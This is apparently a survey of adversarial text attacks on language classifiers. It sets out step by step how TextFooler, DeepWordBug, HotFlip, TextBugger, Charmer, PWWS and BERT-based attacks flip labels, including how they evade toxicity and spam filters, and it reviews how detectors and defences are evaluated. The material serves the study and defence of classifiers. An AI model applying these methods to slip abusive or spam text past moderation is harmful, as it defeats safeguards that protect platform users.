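# Adversarial text attacks on language-understanding benchmarks and the comparison of detectors across them

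## Adversarial texts, the classifiers they target and the detector's task

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, mislabels it, while a human reader would still label it as before. The alteration may be a swapped synonym, a misspelling or a reworded clause. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), who collected 1.5 million such texts in *TCAB*, trace the practice to spammers who began evading mail filters in the early 2000s. Free software now lets anyone with a computer generate adversarial texts by the thousand.

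The classifier under attack is called the victim model. A detector is a separate procedure that predicts whether an attack has altered a text. Researchers compare detectors by running them on a mixture of adversarial texts and clean ones, which are unaltered texts from a benchmark.

### The benchmark tasks

Most of these texts come from datasets that other researchers built to measure language understanding, without attacks in mind. The most common task is sentiment analysis, in which the classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews. IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains restaurant reviews. In AG News, the classifier assigns a short news item to one of four topics. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues,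 2022) gives a median length of 16 tokens (roughly, words) for SST-2, 44 for AG News, 152 for Yelp and 161 for IMDB. Changing two words therefore alters an eighth of a typical SST-2 sentence but little more than one per cent of a typical IMDB review.

In abuse detection, the classifier labels a comment toxic or non-toxic, and people who post abuse have a motive to evade it. Asthana and colleagues use 159,686 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, 24,783 from a dataset named Hatebase and about 1.8 million from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. They attack only toxic comments that the victim model correctly labels toxic. Someone might want harmless text to look toxic, for instance to trick another user into a ban, but the researchers expect this to be much rarer than abusers trying to get past the filter.

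In textual entailment, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence does not entail the first. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses that pair as a diagnostic example. GLUE is a collection of nine existing English tasks, including SST-2, several entailment sets, and tests of paraphrase and grammatical acceptability. Eight of the tasks require a category as the answer. The ninth requires a similarity score from 1 to 5, so "flipping the label" has no direct meaning there. Adversarial GLUE, a later offshoot with some 5,000 human-checked attacks, measures whether models still answer correctly but does not evaluate detectors.

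The victims are usually language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, pre-trained on large quantities of text, which researchers then train further on one benchmark. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa labelled 94.9% of SST-2 test sentences correctly before one word-substitution attack and 40.8% after it. The attack therefore flipped 57% of the labels the model had got right, a share known as the attack success rate. RoBERTa is much smaller than current chat models, but the field still uses victims of its size. Tuck and Verma (2025), for example, test RoBERTa and its relative DeBERTa on IMDB, AG News and Yelp in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*.

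### What counts as an adversarial text

Yoo and colleagues state the definition formally. Write F for the victim model, H(x) for the true label of a text x, and x′ for the altered version. Then x′ is a successful adversarial text if

H(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′), and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every i from 1 to c.

The equality on the left requires the victim to have classified the original text correctly. Without it, ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. The inequality requires the alteration to have changed the victim's answer. Each Cᵢ is a constraint that returns 1 if the altered text satisfies it. For example, TextFooler, a popular attack, requires the original and altered texts to have a cosine similarity above 0.5 when a separate sentence encoder turns them into vectors.

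The formula contains no H(x′), so it does not require a human reader to give the altered text its original label. The constraints are meant to substitute for that reader's judgment, but they can fail. Asthana and colleagues show an attack that changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The victim model answered "positive", which was correct for the altered text. Only human readers can check whether the original label still applies, a property known as label preservation.

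*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) carries over the usual definition from vision, which adds a perturbation δ to the input and bounds its size, ‖δ‖ < ε. This suits images because pixels are numbers, and an attacker can shift every one of them by an amount too small to see. Words cannot be changed by such small amounts. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews the standard image distances and finds that none transfers cleanly to text. Counting changed elements puts "bad" as far from "awful" as from "good". Measuring the largest change in any coordinate requires a vector for each word, and a misspelt word may have none. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) adds that readers can usually see even a small change to a text. Papers on text attacks still call the changes "imperceptible",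 but for text this can mean at most that a reader would suspect nothing.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that many later benchmarks use, implements 16 published attacks as combinations of four kinds of component.

- The goal function says when the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. The function also scores how close a candidate has come.
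- The transformation proposes candidate texts: synonyms from a thesaurus, words with similar vectors, typing errors, or letters that look alike.
- The constraints throw out candidates that stray too far from the original.
- The search method decides which candidates to try, and in what order.

Morris and colleagues, for example, ran TextFooler on a BERT classifier that was 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" is positive. TextFooler's search first ranks the words by how much each affects the classifier's prediction. Its transformation then finds words whose vectors are close to that of the top-ranked word. Its constraints discard substitutes that are too distant, are a different part of speech or change the sentence's overall vector too much. If a remaining substitute flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence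 in the original label and moves to the next word. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" was enough to make the classifier label the sentence negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

Some such shortcut is necessary because a sixteen-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word has 9¹⁶ versions, nearly two quadrillion. Other attacks use a beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step, or a genetic algorithm, which makes new versions by combining the better ones.

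Changing one component of an attack can greatly change how often it succeeds. Morris and colleagues tried TextFooler against BERT on sentences from SST-2, and it succeeded on 94.8% of them. Yoo and colleagues ran a variant with stricter similarity constraints on the same dataset and got only about 80 successes from 1,700 sentences, too few to include in their experiments.

Attacks also differ in how much information about the victim they require. A white-box attack has access to the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate which substitution would most increase the victim's error. A black-box attack uses only the victim's outputs, which it obtains by querying the victim with candidate texts. Some attacks fall between these two types. Of the twelve attacks in TCAB, two have full access to the victim, five assume some information about it, and five only query it.

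Attacks can be slow because they query the victim classifier many times for each text. The nine attacks that Colombo and colleagues ran averaged about 800 queries per text, and Asthana and colleagues capped theirs at 500. Yoo and colleagues report up to 44 hours for 5,000 IMDB reviews, or about half a minute each, and some of the searches in TextAttack took more than four days for 1,000 texts. This is why benchmark builders generate adversarial texts once and publish them. Detectors may also have to query the victim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RTD-Guard* that one well-known detector makes a query for every word of the text it examines, while their own makes two in total.

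### Detection and defence

The operator of a classifier can respond to attacks with defence or detection. Defence, in the narrow sense usual in this literature, means getting the classifier to label adversarial texts correctly. Detection means flagging suspect texts without changing the classifier. The operator can then ignore the flagged texts or pass them to a human, according to *RedHerring Attack* (2025).

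Yoo and colleagues argue for discarding adversarial texts. A company that runs sentiment analysis on reviews wants to know what its customers think, and an adversarial review does not come from one of them, so counting it would distort the results even if its label were correct. Another argument for discarding is that the best-known defence, adversarial training, can reduce accuracy on clean text. In this defence, developers train the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels. Morris and colleagues tried it on a small, older type of network for SST-2. Accuracy under attack by TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but accuracy on clean sentences fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. That network had only 3,000 training sentences, so a larger model might not lose as much. Colombo and colleagues also object that robust training covers the kinds of attack its designers anticipated and may fail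 against new ones.

However, flagging a text does not determine its correct label. A moderator still has to decide whether a flagged comment is abusive, and every false alarm removes a genuine user's review or post. A service that has to answer every request cannot discard flagged texts. The two approaches also overlap, since some detectors undo suspicious substitutions and so produce a corrected label.

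*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that is robust within distance ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust within ε/2, even though detection doesn't require finding the correct label. The proof assumes that the detector passes clean inputs and that, for every altered version within ε of a clean input, either the detector flags it or the original classifier still labels it correctly. Given an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a version that the detector passes, and uses the original classifier's label for that version. The search always succeeds because the clean input is within range, and the label is correct because any version it finds is within ε of the clean input. For example, if distance is the number of replaced words, a detector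 that is robust to four replacements yields a classifier that is robust to two.

The search is far too slow to use, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr revisited 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Many text attacks require the altered text to stay similar in meaning to the original. Similarity of meaning does not add up the way a distance does, so the argument does not apply to these attacks without changes. The theorem still gives good reason to doubt a detector that appears to stop nearly every attack when no one has been able to build a robust classifier.

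### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. In what follows a higher score means a more suspicious text. (Colombo and colleagues let theirs run the other way, which changes nothing of substance.)

A four-word film review from the paper by Mozes and colleagues illustrates an attack and its detection. A RoBERTa victim model correctly classifies the original, "first good then bothersome", as negative with 74.5% confidence. A genetic-algorithm attack replaces "bothersome" with "galling", which means much the same, and the victim now classifies the review as positive with 88.7% confidence. The detector, FGWS, replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning, here "galling" with "annoying", and queries the victim again. The victim now classifies the review as negative with 91.3% confidence, which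 leaves 8.7% for positive. The detection score is the drop in confidence in the label given to the attacked text, here positive, so it is 0.887 − 0.087 = 0.80. Mozes and colleagues had set the threshold so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. The score exceeded this threshold, so FGWS flagged the review.

FGWS can miss adversarial texts and flag clean ones. An attack changed three words in "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist", and the victim model classified the result as negative with 84.4% confidence. FGWS replaced only "unmistakable", which the attacker had not changed, and the model's confidence in its wrong answer rose to 97.8%. The resulting score was −0.13, so FGWS did not flag the text. It did flag a clean sentence about "a tony hawk skating video", which scored 0.49 after FGWS replaced the skateboarder's name with "kevin pitch".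 Another clean sentence scored zero and was correctly left unflagged.

Over a whole test set these four outcomes become counts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 texts, with this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial texts | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Clean texts | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also known as recall) is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that it flags, here 50 of 500, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, here 400 of 450, or 89%. Precision also depends on what share of all the texts are adversarial. If only one text in a hundred were adversarial, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 7.5%.

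Yoo and colleagues describe TPR in words that define precision, but their numbers follow the usual meaning of TPR, which is recall. A reader can check this using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For one attack on IMDB, they report a TPR of 96.6% at an FPR of 10%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, those rates imply a precision of 90.6% and an F1 of 93.5%, which matches the F1 they report.

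Lowering the threshold can raise TPR and FPR but never lower them. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random adversarial text gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. A detector that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. In the four FGWS examples, the adversarial scores are 0.80 and −0.13 and the clean scores are 0.49 and 0. The adversarial text has the higher score in two of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, as expected for a sample chosen to show one outcome of each kind.

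## Attacks that change characters

The simplest way to alter a text is to misspell it. Readers can get past most typos, so a character edit seldom changes the label a human would give, but it can greatly change the victim model's input. The best-known character attacks date from 2017 to 2019, when the victim models were small networks trained for a single task, so their success rates are a poor guide to how they would perform against current models.

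### Why one typo can matter

Most language models use a tokeniser to cut text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, then look up a vector for each token. A common word usually has its own token, while rarer strings are split into several. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token, but the misspelling "develoment" becomes three, "de", "vel" and "oment". The model no longer receives the vector for "development" and has to recover the word from fragments that rarely appeared together in its training text. Some fragments are rare in any context. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and "sembly", and few training texts contain the token "sembly".

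Broken tokens are only part of the explanation. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on text split into single characters. Models with only pre-training produced incoherent continuations, but models also trained to follow instructions coped much better. Typos also fool models that read one character at a time, which have no word tokens to break. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, let an attacker make one character edit per sentence in SST-2. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a model that reads whole words, from 70.3% to 32.6% for one that reads characters, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which reads subword pieces.

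The whole-word model lost least because it maps every word outside its vocabulary to a single "unknown" token. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" becomes the same input, so an attacker has little to choose from. For the other two models, each misspelling is a different input, and the attacker can keep trying until one works.

### Choosing which words to misspell

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It needs only the victim's output scores. Write F for the victim's score for its predicted class and x₁…xₙ for the words of the text. The attack first scores how much each word xᵢ matters, in one of four ways:

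- Replace-1 is the drop in F when the "unknown" token takes the place of xᵢ.
- The temporal head score is F(x₁…xᵢ) − F(x₁…xᵢ₋₁), the effect of adding the word to everything before it.
- The temporal tail score is F(xᵢ…xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁…xₙ), the effect of adding it to everything after it.
- The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker sets.

For example, the tail score for "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" compares the victim model's output on "favorite restaurant" with its output on "restaurant".

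The attack then misspells the words in order of their scores. It can swap two adjacent letters ("Comptuer"), substitute a letter ("Computnr"), delete one ("Compter") or insert one ("Comnputer"). The attack limits the edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A swap adds two to this distance, and each of the other edits adds one. The published algorithm keeps editing until it reaches the limit, without checking whether the label has flipped, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

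The main experiments allowed 30 single-letter edits per text. On AG News, the attack with the combined score cut a word-level network's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%, but the news items averaged 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell nearly three quarters of them. The result on a set of spam and ordinary emails is more telling, because 30 edits changed about 16% of the words and accuracy still fell from 96.4% to 25.8% with the tail score. Gao and colleagues also found that the attack on the emails was better at getting ordinary mail blocked than at getting spam through. About 70% of the "unknown" tokens in the data came from spam, so misspelling a message tended to make it look more like spam.

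### Using the gradient

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), is a white-box attack on models that read characters. Such a model represents each character as a list with one slot for every letter of the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot of the letter that is there and 0 everywhere else. Flipping letter a to letter b changes slot a from 1 to 0 and slot b from 0 to 1. If J is the victim's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, then the estimated rise in loss from flipping the j-th character of the i-th word is

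∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾.

The first term is the gradient for the new letter's slot, and the second is the gradient for the old letter's slot. If the gradient for the last letter of "mood" is −0.2 in the slot for "d" and 0.9 in the slot for "P", changing "d" to "P" raises the loss by an estimated 1.1. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every letter and chooses the substitution with the largest difference.

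This saves a lot of computation. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips, and trying them all would take 13,800 runs of the victim model. HotFlip gets all the gradients from one forward and one backward run. However, the formula is a first-order approximation, accurate for tiny changes, while a flip is a jump from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search and recomputes the gradients after each flip. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips that shift the rest of the word along. It also rejects any edit that produces another word in the vocabulary, since that could change the meaning.

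One adversarial text from Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism", and the victim model switched its label for a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The attack success rate over the AG News test set was 98.16%. In a related test, they report changing an average of 4.18% of the characters. They do not give the share of words changed, which must be larger. If a word and its space average about six characters and each edit lands in a different word, changing 4% of the characters alters about a quarter of the words.

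### Mixing typos with word replacement

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) combined typos with synonyms in *TextBugger*. For each important word, the attack makes five candidates. For "foolish", these might be "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" with a zero, and "silly". The attack keeps the candidate that most lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label, whereas DeepWordBug applies its edits without comparing them.

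With white-box access, TextBugger ranks the words by gradient. With black-box access, it queries the victim with each sentence separately, drops those whose label differs from the whole document's, and begins with the one the victim labels most confidently. It then removes each word of that sentence in turn to measure how far the confidence falls. The attack stops when the label flips, or fails if the similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with a sentence encoder, is 0.8 or lower.

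The attack's success rate on IMDB ranged from 65.7% to 100% across ten commercial services and models, with between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words changed. It reached 100% against Amazon's sentiment service, where changing two or three words of a 216-word review was enough on average. The rate was lower against Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, at 60.1% with 5.6% of the words changed. Human readers gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of adversarial texts, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts.

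The share of words changed depends heavily on who measures it. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its tests. It also reports that TextBugger altered 97.67% of the web addresses in Twitter data. The altered links no longer work, so the messages are useless to a spammer who wants people to follow them.

### Typos inside words and characters that look alike

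The attack by Pruthi and colleagues avoids most of this damage by making very few edits. It leaves the first and last letters of each word unchanged, because people read words with scrambled middles fairly easily, and it skips common function words and words of fewer than four letters. It tries every permitted swap, deletion, insertion and neighbouring-key typo until one changes the predicted label. If none does, it keeps the most damaging edit and looks for a second one. Two edits reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 to 24.6%. In a small check, human readers found that 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

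*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduces VIPER, which replaces characters with others that look similar, such as "c" with "ĉ". It replaces each character with a fixed probability and never queries the victim model. Six people who tried to restore the original sentences got at least 93% of the characters right even when VIPER had replaced 80% of them. Part-of-speech taggers fell below 60% of their normal performance when 40% of characters were replaced. Toxicity classifiers were less affected, but replacing a tenth of the characters still lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments. In those comments VIPER had often altered offensive words, so an attacker who targeted such words could probably do better than random replacement.

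### Character edits against language models

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, which searches more thoroughly than older attacks. Charmer first puts placeholders between the characters and at both ends, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Every edit is then a replacement, since inserting a letter replaces a placeholder and deleting a letter replaces it with a placeholder. Charmer tests each position by putting a space there and measuring the victim model's loss. At the 20 most sensitive positions, it tries every character in the alphabet and keeps the best result. It repeats this process until the label flips or it has made ten edits (20 on AG News).

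Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer on SST-2 alongside older attacks, against the same BERT victim model and against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023. They used a faster version of Charmer for Llama.

| Attack | Success on BERT | Average edit distance | Success on Llama 2 | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 41.89% | 8.99 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 50.82% | 5.24 |
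| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | not tested | not tested |
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 95.16% | 17.17 | 85.79% | 20.91 |
| Charmer | 100.00% | 1.47 | 95.47% | 2.55 |

The older character attacks became much less effective against Llama 2, but Charmer lost little of its effectiveness. The older attacks' decline is therefore better explained by their weak search methods than by Llama 2's robustness.

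Later tests on language models mostly use random typos. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that larger models resist typos better but are still affected by them. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of the decisions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model but only 6.0% of those of a 9-billion-parameter model.

A model's resistance to random typos is a poor guide to how well it resists changes chosen by a search. When Li and colleagues altered 10% of the words in IMDB reviews at random, they fooled one of their networks on 0.8% of the reviews. TextBugger fooled the same network on 86.7% while changing fewer words. Current chat models can probably cope with ordinary misspellings, but we can't tell from the random tests or the results on Llama 2 how often a search like Charmer's would succeed against the strongest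 of them.

### What spelling correction removes and what it misses

One countermeasure is to correct the spelling before the victim model classifies the text. Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's output through a Microsoft spelling checker, and the attack's success rate on IMDB fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and from 70.1% to 22.2% against Google's. Against Perspective, the success rate fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker undid fewer than 10% of the word replacements, because replacements such as "silly" are correctly spelled words.

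Spelling correctors also often fail to repair heavier misspellings. Gao and colleagues placed an automatic corrector in front of a news classifier that had 88.45% accuracy on clean text. When DeepWordBug inserted one letter into each chosen word, correction raised accuracy under attack from 12.28% to 82.07%. Accuracy recovered only to 33.67% when the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, because the corrector had fewer of the original letters to work from.

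Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger corrector, a network that predicts each intended word from its context, its first and last letters, and how many times each letter appears between them. Swapping two inner letters changes none of this information, so swaps stopped working. Their best version also replaces anything it cannot recognise with a neutral word such as "a", which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. Under attack by any single edit, BERT's accuracy was 75.0% with this corrector, 67.0% with the best free spelling checker they found, and 47.0% with adversarial training. On a paraphrase task, however, using the neutral word reduced accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because the corrector altered correctly spelled names.

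These defences work best against the typos their designers had in mind. Abad Rocamora and colleagues let Charmer attack two defended BERT models directly, whereas the spelling-checker tests had reused texts made to fool undefended models. One model used the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, and the other used a defence that gives each cluster of easily confused words a shared code. Under the usual rules (no edits to first or last letters, for example), Charmer succeeded on 70.34% of texts against the corrector and 0.96% against the shared codes. Removing only the rule that limits edits to lower-case English letters raised its success rate against the shared codes to 98.09%. With all the rules removed, Charmer succeeded on every text against both defences.

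Look-alike characters need a different repair. Eger and colleagues replaced every unusual character with the nearest-looking standard letter or punctuation mark. This almost completely undid attacks that added simple accents but worked less well against more varied substitutes. It also damaged foreign words in clean English text, and it would strip necessary accents from French or Czech.

An operator could also treat misspellings as a sign of attack, but clean text contains many of them. In the texts that Li and colleagues showed to human readers, 34.5% of the errors predated the attack.

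*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) notes that research on text attacks has concentrated on English, and presents an attack on Tibetan that works syllable by syllable. Misspellings can be harder to define in other languages. Many words in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil have several accepted spellings, and *IndicDetect* (2026) switches between them to test detectors of machine-written text. The switch can change how a tokeniser splits the word without introducing a spelling error. Chinese typos often replace a character with another valid one that looks or sounds like it, as in the examples that *Learning from Mistakes* (2024) constructs, so a corrector needs context to identify the error. In Korean, where a written character combines several letters, *Don't be a Fool* (2024) describes abusive users who alter units smaller than a character.

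## Attacks that replace words

A spelling corrector cannot undo an attack that replaces one correctly spelled word with another. Researchers test most detectors on such attacks. The attacks differ mainly in where their replacement words come from and how they search the possible combinations.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs the victim model's probabilities but not its parameters. It begins by measuring how much each word matters to the victim, a step known as word-importance ranking. Write X for the text, Y for its correct label, F_Y for the probability that the victim gives to Y, and X∖wᵢ for the text without the word wᵢ. If deleting wᵢ leaves the victim's label unchanged, the importance of wᵢ is

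Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

Iᵢ = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)].

TextFooler sorts the words by this score and drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when". It then takes the remaining words in order and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector of the original word. Ordinary word vectors often place "good" near "bad", because the two words appear in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which their makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
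2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that lower the similarity between whole texts too much, as measured by a sentence encoder.
4. It queries the victim with every version that is left. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, provided that one does, and goes on to the next word.

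The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. The paper is inconsistent about step 3. In the prose, each candidate version is compared with the original text, but in the pseudocode it is compared with the current text, which may already contain replacements. Under the pseudocode's rule, every replacement can pass the check even if the text ends up far from the original.

### A worked example

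Take the review "The plot is thin but the cast is charming", which a victim model labels positive with a probability of 0.86. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a real model. TextFooler deletes each of the nine words in turn, with these results for five of them:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| but | 0.64 | 0.22 |
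| cast | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| plot | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.09 |

Deleting "charming" flips the label, so its score is the fall in the probability of "positive" (0.86 − 0.31) plus the rise in the probability of "negative" (0.69 − 0.14). TextFooler does not replace "but", the next-ranked word, because it is a stop word, like "the" and "is".

Suppose TextFooler uses word vectors to find five possible replacements for "charming": "delightful", "lovely", "cute", "seductive" and "charm". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm", which is a noun, and the sentence encoder removes "seductive". The victim gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 with "delightful", 0.83 with "lovely" and 0.58 with "cute". None of these flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "cute", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "cast".

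With "cute" in place, the probability of "positive" is 0.55 for "crew", 0.48 for "ensemble" and 0.39 for "troupe". Both "ensemble" and "troupe" flip the label. The version with "ensemble" is more similar to the original, so TextFooler returns "The plot is thin but the ensemble is cute". The attack makes 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates.

The victim now labels the review negative with a probability of only 0.52, compared with 0.61 if "troupe" had been used. TextFooler stops at the first word whose replacement changes the label, and among the replacements that do so, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. It can therefore leave a text very close to the decision boundary, where the victim assigns two labels equal probability.

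### How well TextFooler works

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6%. It changed 13.9% of the words and made 827 queries per review on average. On AG News, it cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, changing 22.0% of the words and making 357 queries per article on average.

The ranking matters a lot when the attack may change only a fixed share of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words on AG News but chose them at random, the classifier's accuracy fell only to 80.8%. The sentence-similarity check makes the attack slightly weaker but removes some bad substitutes. In the phrase "melrose place", for example, TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off.

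Despite its filters, the attack makes errors that a reader would notice. It changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to a different sense of "show". It also changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun.

### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large hand-made database of English words. PWWS takes the best available substitute for each word into account when setting the order of replacement, whereas TextFooler sets that order before evaluating any substitutes.

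Write P(y|x) for the probability that the victim gives to the correct label y. For each word wᵢ, PWWS computes two quantities:

- The saliency Sᵢ = P(y|x) − P(y|x̂ᵢ), where x̂ᵢ is the text with an "unknown" token in place of wᵢ.
- The best probability change ΔPᵢ = P(y|x) − P(y|xᵢ*), where xᵢ* is the text with wᵢ replaced by whichever synonym lowers the probability most.

It then sorts the words by

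Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ),

and makes the chosen replacements in that order until the label flips. The saliency usually has little effect on the order. Two words whose saliencies differ by 0.1 get weights that differ by only about 11%, so ΔPᵢ decides most cases. PWWS also picks every substitute by testing it alone in the original text, and it does not reconsider the choice after other words have changed.

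For a named entity, such as a person or a place, PWWS also adds as a candidate the most frequent entity of the same type that never appears in texts with the correct label. The swap keeps the grammar intact but changes the facts, so a news item about one city can become an item about another.

PWWS reduced a small network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% while changing 3.81% of the words. A variant that chose substitutes in the same way but went through the words in reading order reduced accuracy to 10.00% and changed 15.06% of the words. PWWS was much weaker on AG News, where it left a network of the same type with 56.72% accuracy.

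*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) points out that WordNet gives the same synonyms for a word regardless of the sentence. In one example from Ren and colleagues, PWWS changed "this movie was funny as hell" to "this movie was laughable as hell". The victim model's prediction changed from positive with 96.72% confidence to negative with 74.78% confidence. "Laughable" is a synonym of "funny" in some sentences, but here it sounds like an insult. TextAttack's version of PWWS does not check part of speech or sentence similarity. Its only constraints are that it cannot change stop words or change any word twice.

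*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still uses WordNet synonyms. It substitutes them for influential words, which it finds with LIME, a tool for explaining a model's predictions.

### BERT-Attack and BAE

A masked language model, such as BERT before fine-tuning, predicts hidden words from the words around them, so an attacker can use it to propose replacements that suit the context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". Word vectors might suggest "broke" for "poor", while a model that uses the context could suggest "terrible".

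BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. It then replaces the top-ranked word with a mask token, takes the language model's 50 most likely predictions, and removes those that are a different part of speech or give a sentence similarity below 0.8. The remaining steps follow TextFooler. BAE can also insert a new word beside an existing one, so it has four modes: replace, insert, do either, or do both at the same position.

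On MR, a set of sentences from film reviews, BAE with replacement alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%. TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%, and BAE with both replacement and insertion reduced it to 19.2%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacement was weaker here because the BERT model used for the attack and the classifier started from the same parameters, so words that the first model rates as likely may affect the classifier less. TextAttack's *BAE* implements only replacement, so it doesn't test detectors on inserted words.

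*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) masks each word to measure its importance but leaves the text unmasked when generating replacements. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the language model would have no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog". Leaving the word visible steers the predictions towards its meaning, and a single run of the model supplies candidates for every position. The attack is limited to the most important words, up to a set percentage.

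BERT splits rare words into several pieces, so BERT-Attack has to build their replacements from pieces too. If a word has t pieces and the model gives K options for each, there are Kᵗ combinations. The attack joins the pieces in each combination, ranks the results by how likely they are under the language model, and keeps the top K.

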